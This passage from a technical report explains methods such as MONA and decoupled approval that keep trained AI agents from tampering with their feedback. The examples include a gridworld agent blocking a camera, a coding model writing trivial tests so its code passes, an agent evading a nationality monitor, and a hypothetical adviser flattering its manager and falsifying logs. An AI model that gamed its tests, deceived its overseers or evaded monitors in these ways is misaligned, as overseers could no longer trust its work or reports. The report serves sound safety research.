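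The researchers then varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps of reward that training counts toward an action. With accurate approval, agents with a horizon of one step pushed in a single box, and agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, short-horizon agents often failed at the task. In the example above, the right move beats the wrong one by only 0.02, so a little noise can reverse the order. A longer horizon helps because training can then count the actual reward for getting a box into the hole. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without tampering, though a designer who cannot recognise tampering would have trouble finding that horizon.

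Without approval, agents also needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. But they tampered less than agents with very noisy approval, so using a bad forecaster can lead to more tampering than using none.

MONA could also undo tampering that an agent had already learned, so it must do more than keep the agent from discovering how to tamper. Given a neural network that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it to do the intended task in about as many steps as training from scratch took.

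#### When the overseer has to learn what to approve

The perfect approval in these experiments came from a policy that already knew how to do the task, which a real overseer would not have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on examples. One predicted the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of tampering, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

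Heath first confirmed the original contrast using the results that Farquhar and colleagues released. The table compares those results with Heath's best run using learned approval.

| Training | Tampered | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything also fails to tamper. This agent's average true return was −0.36, close to the −0.50 of an agent that wanders for all 50 steps. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each configuration once. More training might produce a competent agent or bring the tampering back. The experiment does show that the 99.9% result depended on much better approval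 than a simple learned overseer provided.

### Code that passes its own tests

In a second experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It supplied part of the evidence used to evaluate it, like the adviser that keeps its own delivery log. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the fraction of tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character.

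Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the code's later score.

The agent with ordinary training got a higher observed return than the MONA agent but did worse on high-quality held-out tests. On one problem that asked for a function to sort a list, the MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code passed all ten by returning the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting also made the code eight characters shorter, which added another 0.016 points.

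Both agents tried easy tests during training. MONA didn't reinforce them, because an easy test scored no higher than a demanding one at the step where the agent wrote it. But a company that chose between the agents by training score would have picked the worse programmer, because that agent scored higher.

MONA did not prevent cheating within the second step. Farquhar and colleagues sometimes saw the agent write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, because such code is long. A designer who had foreseen only the easy tests might not have included that penalty.

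In the third experiment, the two-step loan task, the agent given ordinary training learned to use the applicant's nationality without alerting a monitor that checked for mentions of it. The agent trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application barely affected its decisions.

### How much the approval may depend on outcomes

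Approving actions one by one is a lot of work for a manager. One shortcut is to let a frozen model finish the task after each action and use the result as the approval. Because the frozen model doesn't learn, the agent can't coordinate with its future self. But in the loan task, the hidden nationality reappeared with this shortcut, because the agent only had to find summaries that the frozen model would react to predictably.

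They describe six ways to construct approval, which the table lists starting with the safest. With each row, the approval depends more on outcomes. The examples apply each method to the adviser.

| Source of the approval | What it would mean for the adviser | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts the result of finishing the task personally | The manager asks whether this report would help if the manager took over tomorrow | Rejects any plan the manager couldn't carry out |
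| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The manager asks whether this report will help the adviser's later work | The manager can misjudge it |
| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | Traders in a prediction market bet on how the purchase will turn out | The predictor may foresee tampering and count it as success |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation, or for real | The manager uses the report to run the rest of a simulated purchase | The report can steer the manager into completing the tampering |
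| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | The adviser runs the simulated purchase, and the manager scores the result | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | The manager waits for the real result | Equivalent to ordinary training |

The third row is less safe than it looks, because a trader who noticed that slanted reports were winning over the manager would bet on a high rating. The manager would then approve the reports without knowing why the price had risen. The company could reduce the problem by having traders bet on the warehouse's count of late orders instead, but their bets would still reward any trick that lowered the count.

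Farquhar and colleagues expect the kind of approval in the second row to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. It requires less of the manager than the kind in the first row, since people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have produced.

Simulated hindsight, which Liang and colleagues used to make shopping chatbots more honest, belongs near the fourth row. It protects against misleading pitches, a single-step problem that MONA does not address, but it lets some outcomes affect the score again. Farquhar and colleagues think foresight is safer for future superhuman systems, combined with other methods for the single-step problem. For an adviser that mainly misleads its manager with sales talk, simulated hindsight probably prevents more harm today.

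### Choosing the step and the horizon

MONA protects only against plans that take more than one step, so its protection depends heavily on how the designer defines a step. If the company treats the adviser's whole month as one step, all 29 reports fall within it, and the adviser can use them to influence the score. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making the step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For the adviser, that might be one day's report and the log entries behind it.

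Steps can also be too small. If an agent were booking a restaurant table on a computer and each step were a single click, Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, would rather group perhaps 100 actions into one step. Shah would also let the overseer see the screen that immediately follows, which should prevent many silly mistakes at little risk. An overseer who wrongly approves a click on "Menu" can approve going back at the next step, but wrongly approving one step of a dangerous plan may be harder to reverse. The size of a step should therefore also depend on how much damage the agent could do in it.

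If optimising over one step is too restrictive, a designer can add up the immediate rewards of the next few steps and the overseer's approval at the end of them, and ignore everything after that. This differs from using a low discount factor, which shrinks distant rewards but never removes them.

Scores beyond the cutoff can still influence the agent indirectly. Suppose each action is trained on the scores of the next five days. The reward for Monday's action depends on what the adviser will do on Friday, and Friday's action is trained on scores from the following week. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be more benign than optimising for the later scores directly, but they say its effects are hard to predict.

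The longest safe horizon depends on how long the tampering takes. In a version of the gridworld where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, longer horizons were safe when the agent needed more boxes. But a designer won't usually know the length of the shortest dangerous plan, and an agent may take the first few steps of that plan by accident. A gridworld agent that had blocked the camera by accident would need very little foresight to push in the second box.

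A longer horizon doesn't always raise the return. In a small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the better short-term choice happens to lead to the better final result. A designer shouldn't count on such cases.

### Whether an overseer can see far enough

MONA can make it hard for an agent to learn good strategies as well as bad ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would have had difficulty learning to play it. Losing such moves has no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. Losing them makes more sense for the adviser, since a strategy that nobody understands might work by deceiving the manager.

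Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the trade-off was worthwhile in a 2020 essay, *Arguments against myopic training*. Farquhar and colleagues cite the essay when they discuss the limits of their method. Shah replied to Ngo at length several years before the MONA paper.

Ngo's first objection is that predicting which actions will work is much harder than recognising good results. In ordinary training, a supervisor who can't tell whether an email is good can give it no reward and wait for the reply, but in myopic training the supervisor has to judge the email as soon as the agent sends it. Shah answered that someone has to predict long-term effects in any case, because nobody can wait a hundred years to score an action. Shah would rather have people make those predictions, perhaps with help from AI, than leave them to an agent that may not share their idea of a good outcome.

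Ngo's second objection is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. Ordinary training with the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

leads to the same best behaviour as myopic training on M. Take γ as 1, and suppose the best action on Monday has an approval of 6 and the best action on Tuesday, the last day, has an approval of 5. The equivalent rewards are 6 − 5 = 1 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, which add up to Monday's approval of 6. If a myopic agent can earn high approval by planning years ahead, training may teach it to plan years ahead.

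Shah accepted the equation and agreed that myopic training need not produce a short-sighted mind, but disagreed about the effects of mistakes. A small error in an ordinary reward can make a catastrophic plan worthwhile, because the agent looks for any route to a high reward. Shah thought a small error in approval was unlikely to do so, since the overseer would also have to approve the steps along the way. For example, if an agent began to seize power to collect more berries, the overseer would disapprove even if the plan would work.

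Ngo pointed out that the equation also assumes the agent can't influence its scores. Suppose the adviser could overwrite its score on day 20. An ordinary agent would have a reason to work toward that opportunity, while a myopic one would at most use it when it arrived. Ngo thought that, with basic precautions, agents were unlikely to stumble on a way to tamper with training code. He took the possibility of agents manipulating people more seriously.

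Ngo's example of manipulation is an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts and reads the rest of the book, is swayed by the propaganda and gives a higher score. Ngo argued that a prediction too vague to contain the propaganda is probably also too vague for supervising difficult work, such as choosing the right bolts for a rocket months before assembly. Shah's answer was to make the overseer more capable than the agent, for example by having copies of the AI debate each other in front of a judge.

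Ngo's argument is strong for the rocket but much weaker for the adviser. A manager can tell that phoning a late supplier is useful without predicting the wording of the report on day 20. The coding experiment is similar, because checking that a test is correct doesn't require predicting the program. MONA therefore looks most promising where people can recognise good individual steps, even if they can't verify the final result. Nobody has shown that it works for long projects in which the value of a step is in doubt.

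Early in the exchange, Shah suggested that the supervisor could watch everything the agent did before approving each action. Ngo objected that this would let the agent use the first few actions to manipulate the supervisor, who would then approve all of them. Shah agreed that the supervisor shouldn't wait that long if manipulation was the concern. Five years later, the MONA paper made this restriction part of its method.

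In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems then available, and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable, because ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it. Coding agents have since become much more capable, so the exception probably covers more cases now. A company can test whether MONA is worth using without having to catch the tampering. It can train one adviser with MONA and one without, give both the same kind of purchases, and have the warehouse count the late orders from each.

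### Selection can restore the long-term incentive

That comparison carries its own risk if the company repeats it and always keeps the winner. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes the incentives that are present from those a learning algorithm responds to. Softening up the manager may raise the adviser's future scores, but myopic training hides that incentive from the adviser. A change elsewhere in the training process can reveal the incentive again, even if the scores stay the same.

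Researchers have studied population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Suppose a company trains ten advisers, each only on same-day scores. One uses a report template that loses it 1 point on the first day and adds 0.5 on each of the next 19 days. Its daily training discourages the template, but after 20 days it is 8.5 points ahead, so the company replaces a weaker adviser with a copy of it. Selection therefore rewards anything that raises the total score over 20 days, even though each adviser's own training is myopic.

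In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero. The best prediction for each was zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. With ordinary training, the program learned to predict zero. Adding population-based training often led it to make a worse prediction at the current step so that the next step would be easier. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more than recommenders trained without it.

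Engineers can cause the same problem by hand. If they try several versions of the adviser each quarter and keep the one with the highest total rating, they are selecting for ratings over the whole quarter, regardless of the horizon set in the training code.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves agents between copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from its own influence. The company could assign each adviser to a different manager every day. If an adviser made a manager more receptive on Monday, the benefit would go to whichever adviser had that manager on Tuesday. Context swapping worked in their simple tests but not in the simulated news service. It also relies on the copies not affecting each other, which would fail if the managers talked to one another.

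When choosing between versions each quarter, the company could instead show samples of each adviser's work to a manager who has never dealt with any of the advisers. An adviser could still be chosen for writing reports that appeal to a stranger, but it would not benefit from having influenced its own manager for three months.

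## Asking for feedback on actions the agent did not take

Myopic training removes the adviser's incentive to influence the manager in ways that raise next week's ratings, but a flattering report can still raise its own rating today. Uesato and colleagues expect myopic training to be enough when a good agent would never come near an opportunity to tamper. The adviser doesn't meet that condition, because it can tamper through the reports it writes as part of its job.

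Their method, decoupled approval, changes which report the manager rates. Each day the adviser's policy independently produces two reports. The company sends the manager the first, and the manager rates the second, which nobody uses. Flattery in the first report can still lift the manager's mood, but the extra points go to the second, whatever it says.

### Approval-directed agents

The idea builds on the approval-directed agents that Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes such an agent as one that picks actions to maximise an overseer's score for them, instead of trying to bring about particular states of the world. Based on one of Christiano's comments, Oesterheld adds that Christiano thought it crucial for the overseer to look only at the action, not its consequences.

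This restriction affects whose reasoning the agent follows. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which holds $1,000. Philosophers disagree about whether to take both boxes. Oesterheld shows that the agent acts according to its own theory of choice if the overseer eventually sees the money, and according to the overseer's theory if the overseer sees only the choice. A manager who rates a recommendation without seeing any deliveries also sees only the choice. The manager has to work out where the recommendation will probably lead, so the adviser learns to follow the manager's reasoning, including its mistakes.

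### Why learning needs an assumption about corruption

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked what an agent can learn when its observed rewards may be wrong. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. An ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so nothing the robot observes elsewhere can contradict the sensor's reading in the shower.

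They describe such errors with a corruption function, a rule that turns the true reward in each state into the observed one. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy that knows which world it is in. Suppose rewards are evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, and every assignment of true rewards and every corruption function is possible. Then, for any policy, starting state and length of time,

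worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy

So no agent can do more than twice as well, by this measure, as the worst one. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, where a true reward of R becomes 1 − R and a different corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and any true reward it gains in one is lost in the other.

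For example, suppose honest and flattering reports both earn an observed reward of 1. In one world honesty is truly worth 1 and flattery 0, and in the mirror world the values are reversed. Over ten days:

| Policy | True reward if honesty is good | True reward if flattery is good | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always flattering | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Half and half | 5 | 5 | 5 |

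Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising. If every kind of corruption is possible, nothing connects the observed reward to the true one. In practice, a designer therefore has to specify which kinds of corruption the scheme should withstand.

Limiting the amount of corruption does not help enough by itself. In some problems, at most two states are corrupt, the agent can move freely between states, and at least half the states at risk have a true reward of ½ or more, yet an agent that maximises observed reward can still lose almost all the available reward. The same is true of an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. With ten states at risk, each agent's worst-case loss approaches 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1.

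The agent does much better if it can learn about one state while in another. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. If an ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent can instead ask about both states from each state, and gets the answers 0 and 1 both times, those answers must be right, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

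Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues call this decoupled reinforcement learning. Suppose at most q states are corrupt and the agent can get from any state to any other. It can then learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, in which case it takes a majority vote. For example, if flattery has distorted the manager's judgement on at most two days, five ratings of the same report on five different days are enough, as long as the manager always gives a report the same number when nothing distorts the rating.

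### The corrupt feedback decision process

In that scheme the agent gets feedback on a randomly chosen state, which may be one it would never visit. Uesato and colleagues keep the agent's current state and vary only the action, so that the evaluator spends time on situations that actually come up. Their mathematical setting is the corrupt feedback Markov decision process, which Kumar and colleagues introduced with REALab. It has nine parts:

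| Symbol | Meaning | For the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states | Everything that has happened so far, including the manager's mood |
| A | Possible actions | Reports it could send |
| K | Possible queries | Reports it could ask the manager to rate |
| D | Possible feedback | Ratings |
| p | How the first state arises | The start of a purchase |
| f | How an action changes the state | How a report affects the manager and the purchase |
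| r | Intended reward | What the company wants from the adviser |
| γ | Discount factor | 0, because approval already covers the future |
| c | Corruption function | How the manager's mood changes the rating |

At each step, the agent is in state s, takes action a and submits query k. The action moves the world to a new state s′. The function δ gives the user's true feedback, δ(s, k), but the agent observes c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).

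With approval feedback, each query is an action, and δ is higher for actions the user prefers after considering their expected consequences. The theory assumes that the user judges those consequences accurately.

Since learning is impossible under arbitrary corruption, Uesato and colleagues assume a particular form:

observed rating = δ(s, k) + b(s′)

The bonus b can be large and can depend on the action just taken and everything before it, since all of that shapes s′, but it cannot depend on the query. In their example, pressing a button adds the same number of points to the agent's score whatever the agent has asked about.

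### A worked example

Suppose an honest report has a true approval of 1. A flattering one has a true approval of 0, but sending it adds 5 to the manager's next rating.

| Report sent | Rating if the manager rates an honest report | Rating if the manager rates a flattering report |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Flattering | 6 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the manager rates the report the adviser sent, so only two of the four cells occur. Honesty earns 1 and flattery earns 5, so training reinforces flattery.

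With independent queries, all four cells occur. If the adviser sends each kind of report half the time, honest queries average (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5 and flattering queries average (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5. Both averages are 2.5 too high, but the difference between them is still the true gap of 1. That difference would be the same whatever share of the reports flattered the manager, because both columns are inflated equally.

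Decoupled approval does not require the manager to notice the flattery or know that it raises ratings. Uesato and colleagues call such an evaluator tampering-agnostic. A penalty for tampering fails as soon as the agent finds a form of tampering that the evaluator misses, but under decoupled approval an unnoticed bonus does no harm as long as it is the same for every query. The method does not correct the manager's preferences, so if the manager truly prefers flattering reports, δ is higher for flattery and the adviser will learn to flatter.

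### The policy-gradient algorithm

Uesato and colleagues' first algorithm adapts the policy gradient. It has seven lines:

1. Set the policy's parameters θ to 0.
2. Repeat lines 3 to 6 for each step.
3. Observe the current state s.
4. Draw an action a from the policy, and independently draw a query k from the same policy.
5. Take action a, which leads to state s′, and receive the observed rating d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).
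6. Update the parameters: θ ← θ + α × d̃ × ∇ log π(k | s).
7. End the loop.

In line 6, α is the size of the training step and π(k | s) is the probability that the policy picks k in state s. The term ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make k more likely. A high rating therefore makes the agent more likely both to ask about k and to take action k, since it draws queries and actions from the same policy. The only change from ordinary training on approval is in line 4, which draws k separately instead of setting k = a.

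#### Proof that the bonus cancels

Proposition 7 in the paper establishes that the average update is the same as it would be with no corruption at all. Write g(k) for ∇ log π(k | s), and take averages over everything that can happen from state s under the current policy:

average of d̃ × g(k)
= average of [δ(s, k) + b(s′)] × g(k)
= average of δ(s, k) × g(k) + (average of b(s′)) × (average of g(k))

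The last line splits the average of a product into a product of averages, which is valid when b(s′) and g(k) are independent. They are independent here because s′ depends on the action, which the agent drew separately from the query.

The average of g(k) is zero. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π / π,

average of g(k) = Σ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible queries, whose probabilities always add up to 1. Changing the parameters cannot change that total, so the bonus term is zero and only the true approval is left.

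For the adviser, let θ be the log-odds of an honest report, and suppose the adviser currently reports honestly with probability ½. Then g is +½ for an honest query and −½ for a flattering one.

| Training | Average update, before multiplying by α | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | ½ × 1 × ½ − ½ × 0 × ½ = 0.25 | Towards honesty |
| Ordinary, with flattery's bonus | ½ × 1 × ½ − ½ × 5 × ½ = −1 | Towards flattery |
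| Decoupled, with flattery's bonus | ½ × 3.5 × ½ − ½ × 2.5 × ½ = 0.25 | Towards honesty |

The result concerns the average update. On a day when the adviser both sends flattery and asks about it, the rating of 5 still makes flattery more likely. For a policy that mixes two fixed strategies, Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update never lowers true approval. They have no general proof that a neural network trained this way reaches the best policy.

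In simulations that satisfied the assumption, the algorithm almost always worked. Uesato and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision processes with ten states and four actions, and made the corruption larger than the rewards. They counted an agent as successful if its true return exceeded 80% of what the approving program achieved. Agents trained with decoupled approval succeeded in all 1,000 processes, and agents trained with ordinary approval succeeded in 35%. They also reused the small example in which tampering adds 10 points. The decoupled policy gradient favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time in 95 of 100 runs, while ordinary approval did so in none. The five decoupled runs that failed had starting points from which the agent hardly ever tried the honest action.

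### The Q-learning version

In Q-learning, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, written Q(s, k). The decoupled version moves only the query's estimate towards the observed rating:

Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, k) + α × d̃, with α = α₀ / (M(s) × π(k | s))

Here M(s) counts visits to the state, α₀ is a constant, and π(k | s) is the probability of asking about k. Dividing by that probability is the importance sampling correction. If the agent asks about flattery 10% of the time and honesty 90% of the time, the step size after a query about flattery is nine times the step size after a query about honesty. Queries about flattery are one-ninth as common, so both estimates move at the same rate on average.

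With the correction, the average change in each estimate is

h₁ × (δ(s, k) − Q(s, k)) + h₂

where h₁ is positive and neither h₁ nor h₂ depends on the query. The bonus appears only in h₂, so it shifts all the estimates together. Uesato and colleagues also prove that the gap between any two estimates converges to the gap in true approval. In the worked example, the estimate for honesty ends up 1 point above the estimate for flattery, even if the bonus has inflated both.

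Without the correction, the estimates can favour tampering, a problem statisticians call confounding. This happened in the earlier example, where the policy drifted from honesty to tampering during training. The problem is smaller if the agent rarely tampers at the start. When Uesato and colleagues set the initial estimates this way, the uncorrected version often still learned the honest action. The policy-gradient algorithm needs no separate correction, because ∇ log π already divides by the probability of the query.

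The two policies in the Q-learning version also explore differently. The agent's random actions become rarer with every visit to a state, while its random queries never fall below a fixed rate. The adviser can therefore keep asking about flattering reports long after it has almost stopped sending them.

### When flattery raises only its own rating

Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the observed rating specifically for queries about the same action. Farquhar and colleagues later described decoupled approval as similar to MONA but with stronger assumptions.

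Suppose that receiving a flattering report makes a manager fond of them, which adds 5 to the manager's ratings of flattering reports and nothing to ratings of honest ones. If the adviser flatters on a share p of days, queries about honest reports still average 1, but queries about flattering reports average 5p. Once p exceeds 20%, flattery scores higher, so training makes it more common, which raises its average further. Below 20%, training makes flattery rarer and its average falls, so the result depends mostly on where training starts. An adviser that already flatters often because of earlier training might never stop.

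The threshold is the true gap divided by the bonus, here 1/5. A bonus of 50 would lower it to 2%. Other kinds of influence give different thresholds:

| Effect of sending flattery | Average for honest queries | Average for flattering queries | Flattery scores higher when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 to every rating | 1 + 5p | 5p | Never |
| Replaces every rating with 5 | 1 + 4p | 5p | Never, but the gap shrinks to 1 − p |
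| Makes the manager prefer flattery, 1 to 0 | 1 − p | p | p is above 50% |
| Adds 5 only to ratings of flattery | 1 | 5p | p is above 20% |

The second row shows that some violations only slow learning. A form that caps ratings at 10 has a similar effect, since it brings high ratings closer together without reversing their order.

Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling still gives protection when the agent rarely chooses self-aggrandizing actions, but they leave the proof to future work. If they are right, a company could first train the adviser to imitate honest reports and switch to decoupled approval only once flattery is well below the threshold.

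That would not help if reading the query sways the manager. The manager normally has to read a flattering report to rate it, and if reading it adds 5 to its rating, the averages are 1 and 5 however rarely the adviser sends flattery. The manager should therefore get a plain description of the query, such as "opens with praise and omits three late orders", written by someone other than the adviser. Describing a hidden button to an evaluator is different from pressing it, but with persuasive writing the action and its description can be nearly the same.

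### When the rating arrives late

Uesato and colleagues prove their result for feedback that arrives at the next step. The extension below to later feedback is this report's own derivation.

On day 0, in state s, the agent draws an action a and a query k independently from its policy. The rating arrives on day D as δ(s, k) + B, where B is the combined effect on the manager's ratings of everything that has happened since, including the agent's later actions. If B is independent of k given s, the earlier proof goes through with B in place of b(s′):

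average of [δ(s, k) + B] × g(k)
= average of δ(s, k) × g(k) + (average of B) × 0

The delay does not appear anywhere in this argument. A month of influence cancels just as one day of influence does, on three conditions.

First, the query the agent drew must not affect anything that happens before the rating. If the adviser remembers its query, it can spend the month making that query look good. The training program should seal the query on day 0 and hide it from the adviser, the manager and anyone else who could act on it.

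Second, the influence must raise the ratings of all possible queries equally, which is doubtful when the queries concern the choice of supplier. Suppose the company buys from supplier A and the adviser backdates A's late orders. On day 30 the manager thinks well of A but not of suppliers in general, so a sealed query gains points only if it recommends A. Sealing the query cannot prevent this, because the adviser can praise the company's current supplier without knowing the query. Late decoupled ratings are therefore better for teaching a style of reporting than for teaching the choice of supplier, unless the warehouse keeps the log.

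Third, the program has to calculate g(k) with the day-0 policy, which produced the query. Suppose that policy was honest half the time and the day-30 policy is honest 90% of the time. If the program uses the day-30 policy instead, g(k) is 0.1 for an honest query and −0.9 for a flattering one, so it averages −0.4 over the day-0 queries. A uniform bonus of 5 would then push the policy by −2, towards flattery. The program can use the day-30 policy and still bring the average back to zero if it multiplies each update by the query's probability under the day-30 policy divided by its probability under the day-0 policy.

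Even when all three conditions hold, the updates can become very noisy. Suppose the adviser flatters on a random half of the days, and each flattering report adds 5 points that never fade. Before each update, the program subtracts the average rating. The average update stays at 0.25 because the subtracted number is also multiplied by a factor that averages zero. With a delay of D days, the variance of a single update is 1.5625 × D. To reduce the standard error to 0.125, half the size of the signal, the company needs about 100 ratings if the delay is one day and about 3,000 if it is 30 days. At one purchase a day, collecting 3,000 ratings takes more than eight years.

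If the effect of a flattering report wears off by the next morning, only the last report before the rating matters, and the variance does not grow with the delay. Sending fewer reports between day 0 and day 30 would also reduce the variance, as would giving the program information about known events, such as a port strike, that raise or lower every rating.

### Predicting what would have happened

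An action that the agent did not take has no observed outcome. If the sealed query recommends a supplier that the company did not choose, the manager has to predict how that supplier would have performed. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this can make decoupled feedback harder to give. It also removes much of the reason to wait before giving feedback, since waiting will not reveal the outcome.

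Sometimes the two draws pick the same action, and the manager can then look at real deliveries. Training only on those cases would undo the decoupling. In the worked example, these cases are the cells with ratings of 1 and 5, the same two that ordinary training uses. Letting the manager consult the adviser's log whenever the draws agree is nearly as bad, because a falsified log would raise only the rating of the action taken.

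The prediction should also account for what the adviser will actually do next. A cheap supplier that needs a phone call every morning is a good choice only if the adviser will make the calls. Uesato and colleagues note that approval should ideally reflect the agent's current behaviour, though in their experiments it reflected the best possible behaviour. A manager would have to revise this judgement as the adviser improved, which people may find unnatural.

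A model of the world can supply some of the missing outcomes, as in simulated hindsight. DeepMind's (2019) ReQueST method trains such a model on random behaviour or safe expert demonstrations. It then uses the model to generate hypothetical behaviour, has a user score it, and trains a reward model on the scores, so the agent can get feedback on dangerous actions without trying them. ReQueST designs the hypothetical cases to be as informative as possible, whereas decoupled approval collects feedback on whatever the current policy would do.

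A developer can sometimes run the action that a software agent did not take. For example, a coding agent can restart from a saved copy of its files and try the alternative. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes recent methods for language agents that return to a shared point in a task and carry out alternative continuations. It also covers the case where only a fraction of those branches have observed outcomes. Rerunning is not possible for a decision such as a company's choice of supplier, because the company cannot go back and repeat the same month with a different one.

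Running the branch also lets the queried action influence its own rating. If a queried edit weakens the tests and the evaluator then looks at the test results, the edit gets a high rating for the same reason as before. The frozen model in Farquhar and colleagues' loan task created a similar opportunity. The evaluator should therefore check each branch with tests that the agent could not edit in any branch.

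### Approval before the action

A simpler way to stop an action from influencing its own rating is to rate it before the agent takes it. The agent describes a proposed action to a person, the person scores it, and then the agent acts. The score is final before the action takes effect. The person could also block the action. Uesato and colleagues use this scheme to explain their own.

Rating an action before it is taken does not protect against influence from earlier actions. If Monday's report has made the manager fond of flattery, the manager will approve a flattering proposal on Tuesday. But a manager who starts out uninfluenced can reject the first flattering report, whereas under decoupled approval the adviser can send that report without asking.

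The ability to refuse matters most when one mistake could do great harm. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Trial without Error* that when an agent learns by trial and error, without a model of its surroundings, the only way to prevent every catastrophe during training is to have a person ready to intervene. They looked for ways to reduce the human labour this takes. Decoupled approval makes a bad action less likely in future but does not block it, so the agent may already have taken it before the feedback has any effect.

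Uesato and colleagues call approval in advance impractical because the agent has to wait for a person at every step. With decoupled approval, the adviser can send its report at once and the manager can rate the queries on Friday afternoon.

*Human in the counterfactual loop* proposes a way to consult people much less often. Before each decision, the system flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%. On heads, it asks a person for feedback. Whichever way the coin lands, it predicts what the person would say if asked and uses the prediction as if the person had said it. The system then asks about one decision in 100,000, so a single person could oversee thousands of machines and think carefully about a few cases a day. The system needs to predict people well and must not be able to guess how the coin will land.

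The proposal lets the person answer long after the decision, which for the adviser would bring back the problem of the 30-day rating. If the manager answers after a month of slanted reports, the system learns to predict the opinions of a manager it has misled. The person should either answer before the action has any effect or judge from records that the agent cannot alter.

| Scheme | When the evaluator rates | How an action could still raise its own rating | Can the evaluator stop the action? |
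|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | After the action | By influencing the evaluator or the channel | No |
| Approval in advance | Before the action | Through a misleading description | Yes |
| Decoupled approval | At any time, but on a separate query | By favouring queries that resemble it | No |
| Human in the counterfactual loop | On a small random share of decisions, sometimes much later | By influencing late answers | Only if the system predicts the objection |

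A company can use different schemes for different tasks. Signing with a supplier happens rarely and is hard to reverse, so the manager can reasonably approve each contract in advance. Reports come every day and a bad one does limited damage, so they suit decoupled approval better, especially if the manager rates plain descriptions of the drafts.

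## Scoring with an evaluator the agent cannot change

Decoupled approval relies on a person who can judge each report and foresee its consequences. Other methods let the agent plan the whole month itself, but score its plans by standards its actions cannot change. The adviser then has a reason to phone the supplier on day 12 about a delivery due on day 20, but gains nothing by persuading the manager that lateness hardly matters.

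The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld from Everitt and colleagues, which holds one diamond and two rocks, shows how these methods differ. The user wants only diamonds and corrects the initial rule if the agent passes by. An ordinary agent uses the value tiles to make rocks and diamonds both worth +1.

### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Current-reward-function optimisation changes which reward function scores the agent's future. Let k be the step at which the agent chooses, and let Sₜ and Fₜ be the state and the reward function in force at step t.

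ordinary objective = R(Sₖ₊₁; Fₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Fₖ₊₂) + …

new objective = R(Sₖ₊₁; Fₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Fₖ) + …

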